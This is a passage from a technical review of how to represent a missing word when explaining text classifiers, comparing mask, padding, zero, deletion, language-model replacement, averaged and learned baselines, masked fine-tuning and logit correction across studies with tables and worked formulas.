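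|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| LIME, [MASK] | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| LIME, [UNK] | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Size of the gradient, no baseline | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

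For Integrated Gradients, [MASK] was the best baseline or tied for best in eight of the nine combinations. This is stronger evidence for the mask baseline than the word-masking tests are, because the grading uses nothing that resembles a mask. The zero baseline was at a disadvantage, though, because the program kept the [CLS] and [SEP] embeddings only for the other baselines. The zero baseline apparently erased those markers too.

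The zero baseline also gave the same precision, to two decimals, as multiplying the gradient by the embedding at the real input, whether the path had 100 or 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation would help explain this if the program scaled the whole embedding sum, because every step would then give the network nearly the same input.

For LIME, [UNK] performed better than [MASK]. The researchers suggest this is because fine-tuning includes [UNK] through unknown words and word dropout, but never includes [MASK]. The evidence for this advantage is modest, since about half of the gap in the averages comes from one combination, the token in context on SST-2. On IMDb, deletion performed slightly better than both.

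Other choices mattered as much as the choice of placeholder. When Integrated Gradients explained the probability instead of the logit, the mask baseline's average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.46. The best method for BERT was the length of the gradient vector at the real input, which needs no baseline. However, it can't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction. All the results come from one trained model and one run per setting.

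The test also measures only the ranking of tokens, so an explanation can rank every planted token at the top and still give "the" a positive score. High precision therefore doesn't show that a baseline is neutral.

### A RoBERTa model for which zeros did better

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* reaches a different conclusion about [MASK]. It explains a RoBERTa model that scores texts for agency, meaning a focus on setting and achieving goals. Scores can be positive or negative, so an output of 0 is neutral. The researchers ran Integrated Gradients with 300 steps and four baselines (zero, mask, padding and mean) on several thousand tweets, sentences from film reviews and passages from personal stories.

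The mask baseline had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets. The differences were small but statistically significant, and the other three baselines performed about equally well. The mask baseline's output stayed fairly constant as texts grew longer, but it was consistently further from 0 than the zero baseline's. Padding and mean embeddings gave outputs closest to 0 for texts of 10 to 20 tokens, but their outputs moved well away from 0 for longer texts.

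Masks had the lowest approximation error, which is the relative gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in outputs. Zeros were close behind, and padding and mean embeddings had the highest error. The researchers chose the zero baseline for its overall performance.

These results conflict with those of *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, in which a mask baseline raised the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients from 0.227 to 0.405 for a RoBERTa sentiment model. The two models share an architecture but differ in their task and fine-tuning data, either of which could change how a model responds to the same placeholder. The agency study also found little benefit in masking one word at a time. In that study, Sequential Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about ten tokens and took ten times as long as ordinary Integrated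 Gradients.

### Comparing removal with a real absence

All of these tests judge a removal method indirectly. A model that answers questions about pictures allows a more direct check, since it can also run on the question alone. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used this to compare six removal methods on 100 yes-or-no questions about the contents of images. They removed every image token and measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from those it gave when it received no image. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

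| How the image tokens were removed | Divergence from a run without the image |
|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.37 |
| Mean embedding | 1.38 |
| Padding embedding | 1.45 |
| Black image | 2.72 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 |

Hidden attention came closest to a real absence by a wide margin, but didn't match it exactly. This may be because hidden image tokens still take up positions in the input. The paper's "mask embedding" is the padding embedding, so the experiment provides no evidence about a trained [MASK] token.

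Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also computed Shapley values with each method and combined them into one score per question, which measures how strongly the text pulls the model towards the answer it would give without the image. The methods ranked the 100 questions similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.947 between hidden attention and each alternative, but the average score varied from −0.33 with hidden attention to −0.61 with mean embeddings. A researcher could therefore use any of the six methods to find the most text-driven answers, but the choice would affect the measured size of the effect. The correlations compare whole questions, so they don't show whether the methods agree on which word in a question matters most.

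The result makes hidden attention a good candidate for text classifiers, but it comes from one model and from removing a whole image. A sentiment classifier has no equivalent of a question without its picture. Running it without the word "not" means deleting the word, which turns "This film is not good" into a different review, "This film is good".

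## Can likely words, averages or a searched-for neutral input stand in for a missing word?

Likely words, averages and a searched-for neutral input can all keep [MASK] out of the classifier's input, but none reliably reproduces the absence of a word. Likely words often restore the meaning that removing the original word should take away. Averaging over real text makes the model's average prediction the reference point, and an input chosen for its neutral score can still contain sentiment.

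### Filling the gap with likely words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, measured how the prediction changes when other words take a word's place. Their method uses a pretrained BERT to propose the words and the classifier to score the completed sentences:

1. Replace the word with [MASK] and run BERT, which gives each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary a likelihood of filling the gap.
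2. Put each candidate in the gap and run the classifier on the result.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each by the candidate's likelihood.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

Let q(c) be the likelihood of candidate c, and let p(y | x with c at i) be the classifier's probability for class y once c has replaced word i. Then

$$\bar p_i=\frac{\sum_{c\in C} q(c)\,p(y\mid x_{i\to c})}{\sum_{c\in C} q(c)},\qquad a_i=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{1-p(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\bar p_i}{1-\bar p_i}$$

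The set C contains the candidates with a likelihood above 0.00001. This threshold left an average of 791 candidates per word, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary.

As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores "A wonderful film" 98% positive, and BERT proposes only three words for the place of "wonderful":

| Candidate | Likelihood | Positive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
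| good | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| new | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The products add up to 0.665, a logit of 0.69. The original sentence has a logit of 3.89, so "wonderful" scores 3.2. (Kim and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which would give 4.6.) The reference is 66.5% positive, which isn't neutral. It is the classifier's average prediction when likely words fill the gap in "A ... film". Each word in a sentence has its own reference, so the scores don't generally satisfy completeness.

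Averaging over likely replacement words avoids giving the classifier a placeholder. Kim and colleagues give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which their classifier scores 97.9% positive. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers the score to 89.0%, a fall of 1.75 logits, while replacing it with "a" gives 97.7%. Replacing it with "not" lowers the score to 45.7%, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average.

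Harbecke and Alt (2020) proposed almost the same method in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They subtract probabilities instead of log-odds and draw 100 replacements per word from BERT. They first consider a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It would score "It's a masterpiece." as positive and "It's a ." as negative. Removing almost any word from a positive sentence would change the prediction, while removing words from a negative sentence would not. A mask that pushes the score strongly toward negative would produce the same asymmetry.

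In "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a RoBERTa model correctly classified as negative, only Harbecke and Alt's method gave "forced" a high score. Some of BERT's replacements for "forced", such as "cold" and "old", left the prediction negative, but "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful" changed it to positive with near certainty. Harbecke and Alt also report the standard deviation of these predictions, which depends only on the surrounding words and separately measures how much the choice of word matters at that position.

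They replace completeness with the requirement that each word's scores add up to zero over all classes. They say the two properties conflict, but this is true only if completeness means that the scores add up to the prediction itself. If the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and a baseline, as in Integrated Gradients, there is no conflict. The class probabilities add up to 1 for both the input and the baseline, so the differences add up to zero.

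On SST-2, Harbecke and Alt's scores had an average correlation of 0.52 with scores from deletion and 0.47 with scores from [UNK]. The choice of replacement clearly affects the scores, but Harbecke and Alt did not test which scores are better, and these correlations can't show it.

### Does it explain classifiers better?

In tests by Kim and colleagues, words that people had tagged as neutral in SST-2 received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with [PAD]. The researchers also replaced the top-ranked words, up to 20% of each sentence, with samples from BERT and measured the area under the curve of the falling prediction, where smaller is better. Input marginalization scored 0.497, [UNK] 0.517 and [PAD] 0.528. They left out [MASK] because it never appears in the classifier's training, so these results don't include a mask baseline. In the five-way comparison of accuracy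 after removal, averaging over substitute words often did much worse than masks.

The language model also affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on SST-2 text but kept the same classifier, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, suspected that the replacement test favoured input marginalization because both use BERT to fill gaps. They reproduced the test and added one that deletes the top-ranked words. They also added leave-one-out with deletion, which Kim and colleagues had not included. The table shows the areas for BERT classifiers on SST-2 and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations:

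| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Input marginalization is the best method when the test replaces words with BERT's predictions and the worst when the test deletes them. The same kind of match between method and test may favour [MASK] in word-masking tests. Because the ranking depends on the test, Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with leave-one-out by deletion on four other measures. The third dataset, MultiRC, contains questions about passages and averages about 299 tokens per example.

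For two of the measures, the researchers removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% or 30% of words from the SST-2 training and test sentences, either deleting them or replacing them using BERT, and trained five new classifiers for each setting. If the top-ranked words are the important ones, the new classifiers should be less accurate. With 10% of words deleted, accuracy was 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for input marginalization, a statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. The other five comparisons showed no significant difference. With only five classifiers per setting, these tests could miss a small advantage for either method, but they don't support the claim that input marginalization is better.

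Leave-one-out also better matched the words that human annotators had marked as important. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.534 on SST and 0.232 on MultiRC, compared with 0.519 and 0.093 for input marginalization. Input marginalization had the higher precision on SST. This measure calls for some caution because a classifier may rely on words that people would ignore. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, reject it for this reason, arguing that it measures whether people find explanations plausible.

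For the last measure, Pham and colleagues gave the classifier's final layer random weights, which should change an explanation of the classifier a lot. On SST-2, 71% of leave-one-out scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization.

In their reassessment, Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely candidates instead of all those above the threshold. The two versions gave similar areas in the tests that remove words, but their word scores had an average correlation of only 0.72. This shortcut could account for some of the disadvantage on the other measures.

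### Words that BERT can guess

The more basic objection concerns predictable words. Let q be the likelihood BERT gives the original word, p the classifier's probability on the original sentence, and r its average probability with the other candidates. The difference in probabilities is

$$p-\bar p = p-\big(qp+(1-q)r\big)=(1-q)(p-r)$$

As q approaches 1, the score approaches 0, even if the classifier depends entirely on the word. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC. When its first guess was correct, BERT assigned the original word an average likelihood between 0.81 and 0.86. They conclude that a likelihood of 0.81 limits the word's score to 0.19.

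This limit applies to differences in probability, as in Harbecke and Alt's method. It is much looser for log-odds, which Kim and colleagues use. If p is 0.99, q is 0.81 and every other candidate brings the probability down to 0, the word still scores 3.2 logits. The objection is strongest for words that BERT can guess almost perfectly. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997, and the same calculation limits the score to 0.03 logits.

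Whether a low score for "hot" is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. Harbecke and Alt interpret it as the information a word adds for the model. Since "hot" is easy to predict from "air balloons", it adds almost none. But the low score would mislead a developer who wants to know whether the classifier relies on "hot". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* mentions a broader debate about whether attributions should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Input marginalization is closer to the second.

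### Can the model recover the removed word?

If the network can guess a removed word from its context, the word's influence may survive its removal. 鈴木, 菅原 and 相澤 (2022) tested this in *言語モデルに対するトークンのキャンセルアウト手法の比較*, a Japanese comparison of ways to cancel out a token's influence. They removed 9,000 randomly chosen tokens from SST-2 sentences and measured how much probability a masked language model still gave to the original token at that position. They found similar patterns with 5,000 tokens from BIOS, a collection of short professional biographies.

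With [MASK], the model either recovered the token almost perfectly or gave it almost no probability. Input marginalization produced the same split, because it mostly puts the original word back when BERT gives that word a high probability. Zero embeddings made recovery harder, as did a new variant of input marginalization that gives equal weight to BERT's ten most likely candidates. If BERT gives "good" a likelihood of 0.9, ordinary input marginalization multiplies the result for "good" by 0.9, while the variant multiplies it by 0.1.

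Hidden attention appeared to remove almost nothing, but the test puts it at a disadvantage. The language model predicts the hidden word at that word's own position, where the word's vector remains, so recovering the word there doesn't show that the information reaches [CLS].

In a second experiment, 鈴木 and colleagues trained BERT to predict 27 occupations from the biographies after cancelling names and gendered pronouns. For each occupation, they took the difference in accuracy between women's and men's biographies, and then correlated these differences with the share of women in the training data. A lower correlation means that the model learned less of the gender imbalance:

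| Method used in training | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838 | 86.1% |
| Zero embedding | 0.804 | 86.2% |
| Hidden attention | 0.796 | 86.3% |
| [MASK] | 0.701 | 83.7% |
| Equal weights | 0.517 | 80.5% |

The equal-weights version used two completed texts per biography, usually one with "he" and one with "she". This works well for gender because the two alternatives balance. The ten most likely words for a gap in a film review may not balance, so equal weights don't guarantee a neutral reference for sentiment. Some of the remaining correlation probably comes from words such as "mother" and "husband", which the researchers did not cancel. Zero embeddings made tokens hard to recover in one experiment but hardly reduced the gender bias in the other, so how well a language model recovers a token is an imperfect guide to what a fine-tuned classifier will do.

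Balkır and colleagues also wanted more varied replacements, because BERT put most of the probability on one or a few very common words in their early experiments. They switched to a version of GPT-2 that fills each gap with one to seven tokens, and trained it only on text without hate speech. A generator trained on all the data might produce hateful text around the name of a minority group. The classifier's score would then reflect the generated text, but the explanation would wrongly attribute it to the name.

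Sentiment raises a similar problem, since likely words for the gap in "What a ... movie!" tend to be positive. But SST-2 has no neutral class, unlike hate-speech data, which has a natural one. A generator trained on the opposite class would replace words in a positive review with negative ones, so the word scores would measure a contrast with negative reviews.

### Replacing several words at once

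Deleting a single word rarely lowers accuracy much. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on SST, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points on LIME's samples, which lose about half of their words. Realistic replacements should therefore help LIME more than leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time.

The researchers tested this by filling every gap in LIME's samples with BERT's likeliest word. After they deleted the top-ranked 30% of words from SST-2 and retrained, accuracy was 70.8% with the BERT version and 77.5% with ordinary LIME, so the words the BERT version ranked highest were more useful for classification. The BERT version also did better when they removed 10% or 20% of words, and when BERT replaced the top-ranked words instead, though sometimes by very little. But it agreed slightly less with human annotations,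 with an F1 score of 0.557 compared with 0.568. Training BERT further on SST-2 didn't change that result.

Shapley values with a language model create a different problem. Suppose a classifier gives any sentence with "stone" a logit of 2 and any other sentence 0, so it ignores "stepping". Also suppose that the language model always restores either word of "stepping stone" from the other, but never writes "stone" when both are gone. Then

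$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\text{stepping})=v(\text{stone})=v(\text{both})=2$$

"Stepping" and "stone" each get a Shapley value of 1, although the classifier uses only "stone". Leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0. Faithful removal would give "stone" a score of 2 and "stepping" a score of 0 under either method.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also found, more generally, that some versions of Shapley values give credit to features the model never uses. Harbecke and Alt add that a language model's errors may grow as more words are removed. When every word is removed, which is called the empty coalition, the language model generates sentences without any context. The value of the empty coalition is then the classifier's average output on those sentences, which can favor either positive or negative sentiment.

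### Averaging over real sentences

Another option is to use many real inputs as baselines and average the attributions. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call their version of this for Integrated Gradients expected gradients. Each draw picks a random example x′ from the training data D and a random point α on the path from x′ to the input x:

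$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Averaging the completeness equation over all baselines gives

$$\sum_i \text{EG}_i(x)=F(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[F(x')]$$

The reference is therefore the average prediction, like Lundberg and Lee's base value, rather than 0. Suppose a model gives three quarters of a shop's reviews a logit of 4 and the rest a logit of −4. The average logit is 2, so the word scores of a review with a logit of 3 add up to 3 − 2 = 1. If the method explains probabilities instead, the average is 74%, which corresponds to a logit of about 1.05. The term "average prediction" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states whether the method averages logits or probabilities.

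Neutral words can still receive non-zero scores. In a classifier that adds up one contribution per token, a word's score is its own contribution minus the average contribution of the reference words, instead of minus the mask's contribution. If the shop's reviews have 20 words each and an average logit of 2, the average contribution is 0.1 per word, so "the" scores −0.1 if its own contribution is 0.

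Izzo and colleagues object that a sample of baselines doesn't let the user set the reference value. The user can partly get around this by choosing which reviews go into the sample. If half have a logit of 4 and half have a logit of −4, the average is 0, although no single review is neutral.

The amount of computation depends on the method. A Shapley explanation that runs 1,000 coalitions against 100 background sentences needs 100,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 1,000 for a single baseline. Expected gradients needs only one gradient per draw, but the average is noisy. In the shop example, the reference logits have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average over 100 random draws has a standard error of 0.35 logits. That is half the distance between neutral and the SST-2 model's output for 11 masks. With 500 draws, the standard error is still 0.15.

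Mixing words from a real background sentence into the input can also produce text that nobody would write. Suppose the input is "the film was wonderful", the background sentence is "I hated every minute", and a coalition keeps "film" and "wonderful". The classifier receives "I film every wonderful". Expected gradients avoids this kind of word mixing, but it runs the network on mixtures of unrelated words' embeddings. Sentences of different lengths also have to be cut or padded to match.

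Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients outperformed Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 synthetic benchmarks, mostly by small margins. They also applied expected gradients to images, gene expression and health records, but not to text. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared averaged and single baselines on images and did not identify a best one.

### Searching for a neutral input

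Finding an input with a logit of 0 is easy. The SST-2 model gives 11 masks a logit of −0.69, and many reviews of that length have positive logits. Because the network's output varies continuously with the embeddings, the straight line from the masks to any of those reviews must contain a point with a logit of 0. That point is a neutral baseline, but it mixes the review's embeddings with those of the masks.

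Izzo and colleagues narrow the search by requiring a "fair" baseline. For a one-layer model, they set each feature with a positive weight to percentile p of its distribution, and each feature with a negative weight to percentile 100 − p. In a loan model, p = 30% would combine the 30th percentile of income with the 70th percentile of debt. Raising p from 0 to 100% moves the output continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so some p gives the chosen neutral output.

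Deeper networks are harder because they have no such simple ordering. The researchers split the network into many one-layer models and search backwards from the output, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of hidden layers grows. Their test data had at most 23 features and included no text. The method would be hard to apply to text because a percentile has a clear meaning for a feature such as income, but not for one of the 768 components of a word embedding. Combining percentiles of these components would probably not produce anything like a word.

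### Learning a value for absence

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, don't look for a neutral score. They look for baseline values that remove the effects of the original inputs without adding new ones. To measure this, they split the model's output into interaction effects:

$$I_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The review "not bad" has a logit of 0 with both words masked, −0.5 with only "not" visible, −3.0 with only "bad" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The effect of "not" alone is therefore −0.5, that of "bad" is −3.0, and their interaction is 1.5 + 0.5 + 3.0 + 0 = 5.0. A word's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of each interaction it belongs to, so "not" gets −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0.

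The researchers show that wrong baseline values can break one interaction into several spurious effects. Take the function (a − 2)(b − 3) with the input a = 3, b = 4. Baseline values of 2 and 3 give a single joint effect of 1, and each variable gets 0.5. Baseline values of 1 and 1 give four effects (2, −4, −3 and 6), and the Shapley values become −1 and 0. Their method adjusts the baseline values to make the effects of small groups of variables as weak as possible. In practice, it minimises the average changes in output from unmasking a variable, an objective that does not push the score of the fully masked input towards 0.

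Replacing every removed word with a single learned vector might work for a purely additive sentiment classifier. If the vector contributed m, a word that contributes wᵢ would again have an effect of wᵢ − m. The sum of the absolute effects is smallest when m is the median of the word contributions. Most words in a review carry little sentiment, so the median should be close to 0, and "the" would score about 0. The result could be different in a transformer, where words interact.

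Ren and colleagues tested the method on synthetic functions, tabular data and small images, but not on text. On one synthetic dataset with known answers, it gave correct Shapley values for every variable, while zero baselines gave correct values for 83% of them. The known answers were based on the assumption that the simplest set of interactions is the right one, and the method is also designed to find the simplest set.

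De Cao and colleagues learned a baseline for text. Their method, DiffMask, trains a small network to replace as many input words as possible with a learned vector b while keeping the classifier's output close to the original. They learned b because they did not want to assume that a zero vector carries no information. They applied DiffMask to BERT models for sentiment and question answering. A word's score is the probability that the method keeps it, so the score doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the prediction.

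The training goal doesn't make b neutral either. If the method learned b for a single positive review, b could carry positive sentiment, and every word would look unnecessary. Sharing b across many reviews makes this less likely, since a positive b would interfere with predictions on negative reviews. But if most of the reviews are positive, a slightly positive b could still let the method replace more words overall. A developer could check for this by replacing every word with b, at several sentence lengths, and recording the classifier's logit.

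## Can the classifier be trained or recalibrated so that masks carry no sentiment?

Fine-tuning on masked sentences can train a classifier to treat a mask as a missing word, with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't generally make the fully masked sentence neutral, because the best prediction for a sentence with no visible words is the class frequencies in the training data. Correcting the logits of a finished classifier takes less compute, but it can't fix errors that depend on which words the masks replace.

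### Training on heavily masked copies

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which doubles each training batch by adding an altered copy of every example. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label as the original. A copy of a negative review is therefore still labeled "negative" even if none of the negative words remain. Hase and colleagues accept this because they expect an ideal model to predict from the evidence it has, allowing for the fact that some is missing.

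Across six datasets, Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On SST-2, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.4%. The models also became much more robust to missing words. In the comparison of removal methods on SNLI, BERT models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than standard ones.

However, explanations often scored worse on these models. On short SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues could try every choice of words and pick the best one. The best comprehensiveness score fell from 56.3 to 49.3 points, and the best sufficiency score worsened from −0.9 to 2.7. Because the search was exhaustive, a poor explanation method can't account for the decline.

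Hase and colleagues argue that the standard models' scores were too good, because it is easier to find a few words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when masked inputs are unfamiliar to it. They think it would be a mistake to prefer standard models for seeming easier to explain. The results also fit another explanation, that a model trained to predict from fragments should lose less confidence when words are removed, which lowers comprehensiveness. Not every score got worse. Integrated Gradients improved in sufficiency on all five datasets in the main comparison, but in comprehensiveness only on SNLI.

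These explanation scores come from models trained with tokens hidden from attention, so they are only indirect evidence about [MASK]. Also, if the program rounds the number of kept tokens up, as the paper's definition of an explanation does, every training copy has at least one visible token, and the model never trains on the fully masked baseline.

### What the labels teach about a mask

The training loss shows what a classifier should learn from masked copies. Let x_S be a sentence in which only the words in S are visible. For each such input, the average loss is smallest when

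$$p(y\mid x_S)=P(y\mid x_S)$$

where the right-hand side is the share of training copies looking like x_S that have label y. The program chooses the masked positions without regard to the words or the label, so a mask is not in itself evidence for either class.

A fully masked sentence of n tokens has nothing left but its length, so its ideal logit is

$$v(\varnothing)=\ln\frac{P(\text{pos}\mid n)}{P(\text{neg}\mid n)}$$

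The ideal logit for a fully masked review is 0 only if positive and negative reviews of that length are equally common. If 75% of a shop's reviews are positive whatever their length, the fully masked review should get a logit of 1.10. If 60% of ten-word reviews and 80% of hundred-word reviews are positive, the ideal logits are 0.41 and 1.39. The baseline should then change with length, because length predicts sentiment in that shop's reviews.

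A baseline of this kind need not inflate the scores of neutral words. Suppose that words occur independently of one another within each class and that length is uninformative. The ideal logit is then

$$v(S)=\ln\frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})}+\sum_{i\in S}\ln\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{pos})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{neg})}$$

The first term is constant, and masks add nothing to it. Suppose "wonderful" is 20 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and "the", "film" and "was" are equally common in both. In the shop with 75% positive reviews, "the film was wonderful" has a logit of 1.10 + 3.00 = 4.10, with word scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3.00. Masking every word leaves a logit of 1.10, so the baseline isn't neutral even though the classifier has learned to treat masks as missing information.

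A developer who wants both properties can balance the classes in the whole training set. If only the masked copies were balanced, the model would learn that the classes are even whenever a mask is present. In the same shop's reviews, masking "the" would then lower the logit by 1.10, and leave-one-out would make "the" look positive. The developer could also subtract 1.10 from every logit after training. This makes the baseline neutral, but the threshold for calling a review positive has to move from 0 to −1.10 to keep the same decisions.

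Words in real text depend on each other, so a classifier trained on masked text should still score "What a [MASK] movie!" as fairly positive if most sentences of that form are positive. The ideal prediction is an average over all the ways the mask could be filled. Input marginalization tries to compute this average with a separate language model. Training on masks therefore doesn't remove the difficulty with predictable words such as "hot" in "hot air balloons".

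### Masking at every rate

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend the training to every level of masking. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch intact and masks random tokens in the other half, at a rate drawn separately for each example between 0% and 100%. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets, with five random seeds per dataset.

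Accuracy on intact text did not fall, but training took about twice as many passes through the data. The intact half of the batch was necessary because accuracy dropped and training was often unstable when the researchers used only masked examples.

This procedure can include fully masked sentences. If the program masks each token independently at a rate t, the chance of masking all n tokens is

$$\int_0^1 t^n\,dt=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

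If the number of tokens to mask in each training example is drawn uniformly from zero to all of them, the chance of masking every token is 1 in 12 for a sentence of 11 tokens but only 1 in 301 for a passage of 300. A classifier for long documents may therefore be trained on few fully masked inputs, which are its baseline, and a developer could add some.

Madsen and colleagues compared models' accuracy on fully masked sentences with a class-majority baseline, which predicts the most common class for every input. Full masking leaves only the sentence's length, so a model that handles masks properly should do at least as well as the baseline. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, while those with masked fine-tuning matched it. The SST-2 DistilBERT model fits this pattern, since its published scores for fully masked sentences are all negative. On data that is 56% positive, it would classify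 only about 44% of such sentences correctly.

Baseline accuracy on masked text is limited evidence that the classifier's predicted probabilities match the class frequencies, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. The training loss gives some reason to expect this match, but only the logits can confirm it.

Another problem is that an explanation may mask all the emotional words in a review and leave the rest, a pattern that random masking seldom produces. Hase and colleagues considered training on the inputs that explanation methods create, but this could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. When they tried it in the last pass through the training data, the explanation scores sometimes resembled those of standard models, so they suspected that the models had become less robust.

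Madsen and colleagues instead check whether the model finds the chosen masks unusual. They use MaSF, a statistical test that other researchers developed for image models. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on randomly masked validation sentences and record the distribution of each internal value.
2. Mask the test sentences according to an explanation and calculate how unusual their internal values are under those distributions.
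3. Combine the results into one p-value, and treat the masked data as out-of-distribution if it is below 5%.

Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Some ordinary models also passed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, possibly because fine-tuning on its small training set preserved what they had learned about masks in pretraining. A few models with masked fine-tuning failed at 100% masking, including those for bAbI-2, a synthetic reasoning task. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, because the validation data contained few fully masked examples. That is plausible, but it means the test is least reliable for the fully masked baseline. Passing also doesn't prove that an input is familiar or show whether the output is neutral.

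The researchers then graded explanations by masking the top-ranked words step by step and recalculating the explanation after each step. The grade is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, so a higher number is better and a negative one is worse than chance. These are the results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2:

| Method | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
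| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Size of the gradient | not applicable | 12.2 |

Most of leave-one-out's lead depends on the signs of its scores. Signed scores make it possible to remove the words that support the correct class and keep those that oppose it, which pushes accuracy below what a fully masked sentence would give. Without signs, leave-one-out is only about three points ahead of Integrated Gradients.

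Leave-one-out also has an advantage in the test because both mask words. Madsen and colleagues expected this and consider the advantage legitimate once the model supports masking. They claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but they did not run the same test on explanations of ordinary models, because they consider it invalid when masks are out-of-distribution. The results are therefore stronger evidence that leave-one-out suits these models than that the fine-tuning improved it.

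### Correcting the logits afterwards

Retraining isn't possible when a developer has access only to a model's outputs. Sridhar and colleagues address this case with MCal, which leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its logits. The aim is to reduce missingness bias, the divergence between the class frequencies that a model predicts on altered and on clean inputs. Because a predicted class changes in jumps, gradient methods can't minimise this divergence directly, so MCal minimises a smoother substitute. If f(x) is the list of raw scores for a clean input and z = f(x′) is the list for its altered version, the corrected scores and the loss are

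$$R(z)=Wz+b,\qquad L(W,b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}\big(R(f(x')),\ \text{Class}(f(x))\big)\big]$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The target, Class(f(x)), is the classifier's own prediction on the clean input, so MCal needs no human labels. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers.

The problem is convex, meaning that the loss has no valleys in which training could get stuck above the lowest level. For corrected scores u and target class y, the cross-entropy is

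$$\mathrm{CE}(u,y)=\ln\sum_k e^{u_k}-u_y$$

This is a convex function of u. Since u depends linearly on W and b, the loss is also convex in W and b, and averaging over examples preserves convexity.

Sridhar and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that training always reaches the same optimal solution. Adding the same number to every component of b leaves the probabilities unchanged, so several solutions can be equally good. There may also be no best solution. On clean inputs, the targets are the classifier's own predictions, and multiplying all the logits by a larger number always lowers the loss, so the result depends on when training stops.

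### One corrector or several

Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate corrector for each removal rate, such as 10% or 20%, because the bias grows with the share of missing words. A tool uses the corrector whose rate is closest to the input's. This choice greatly affects word scores in a two-class model.

The SST-2 model's two raw scores are nearly mirror images in the earlier example (−1.56 and 1.61). For such a model, a single corrector amounts to

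$$\text{corrected logit}=\alpha\cdot\text{logit}+\beta$$

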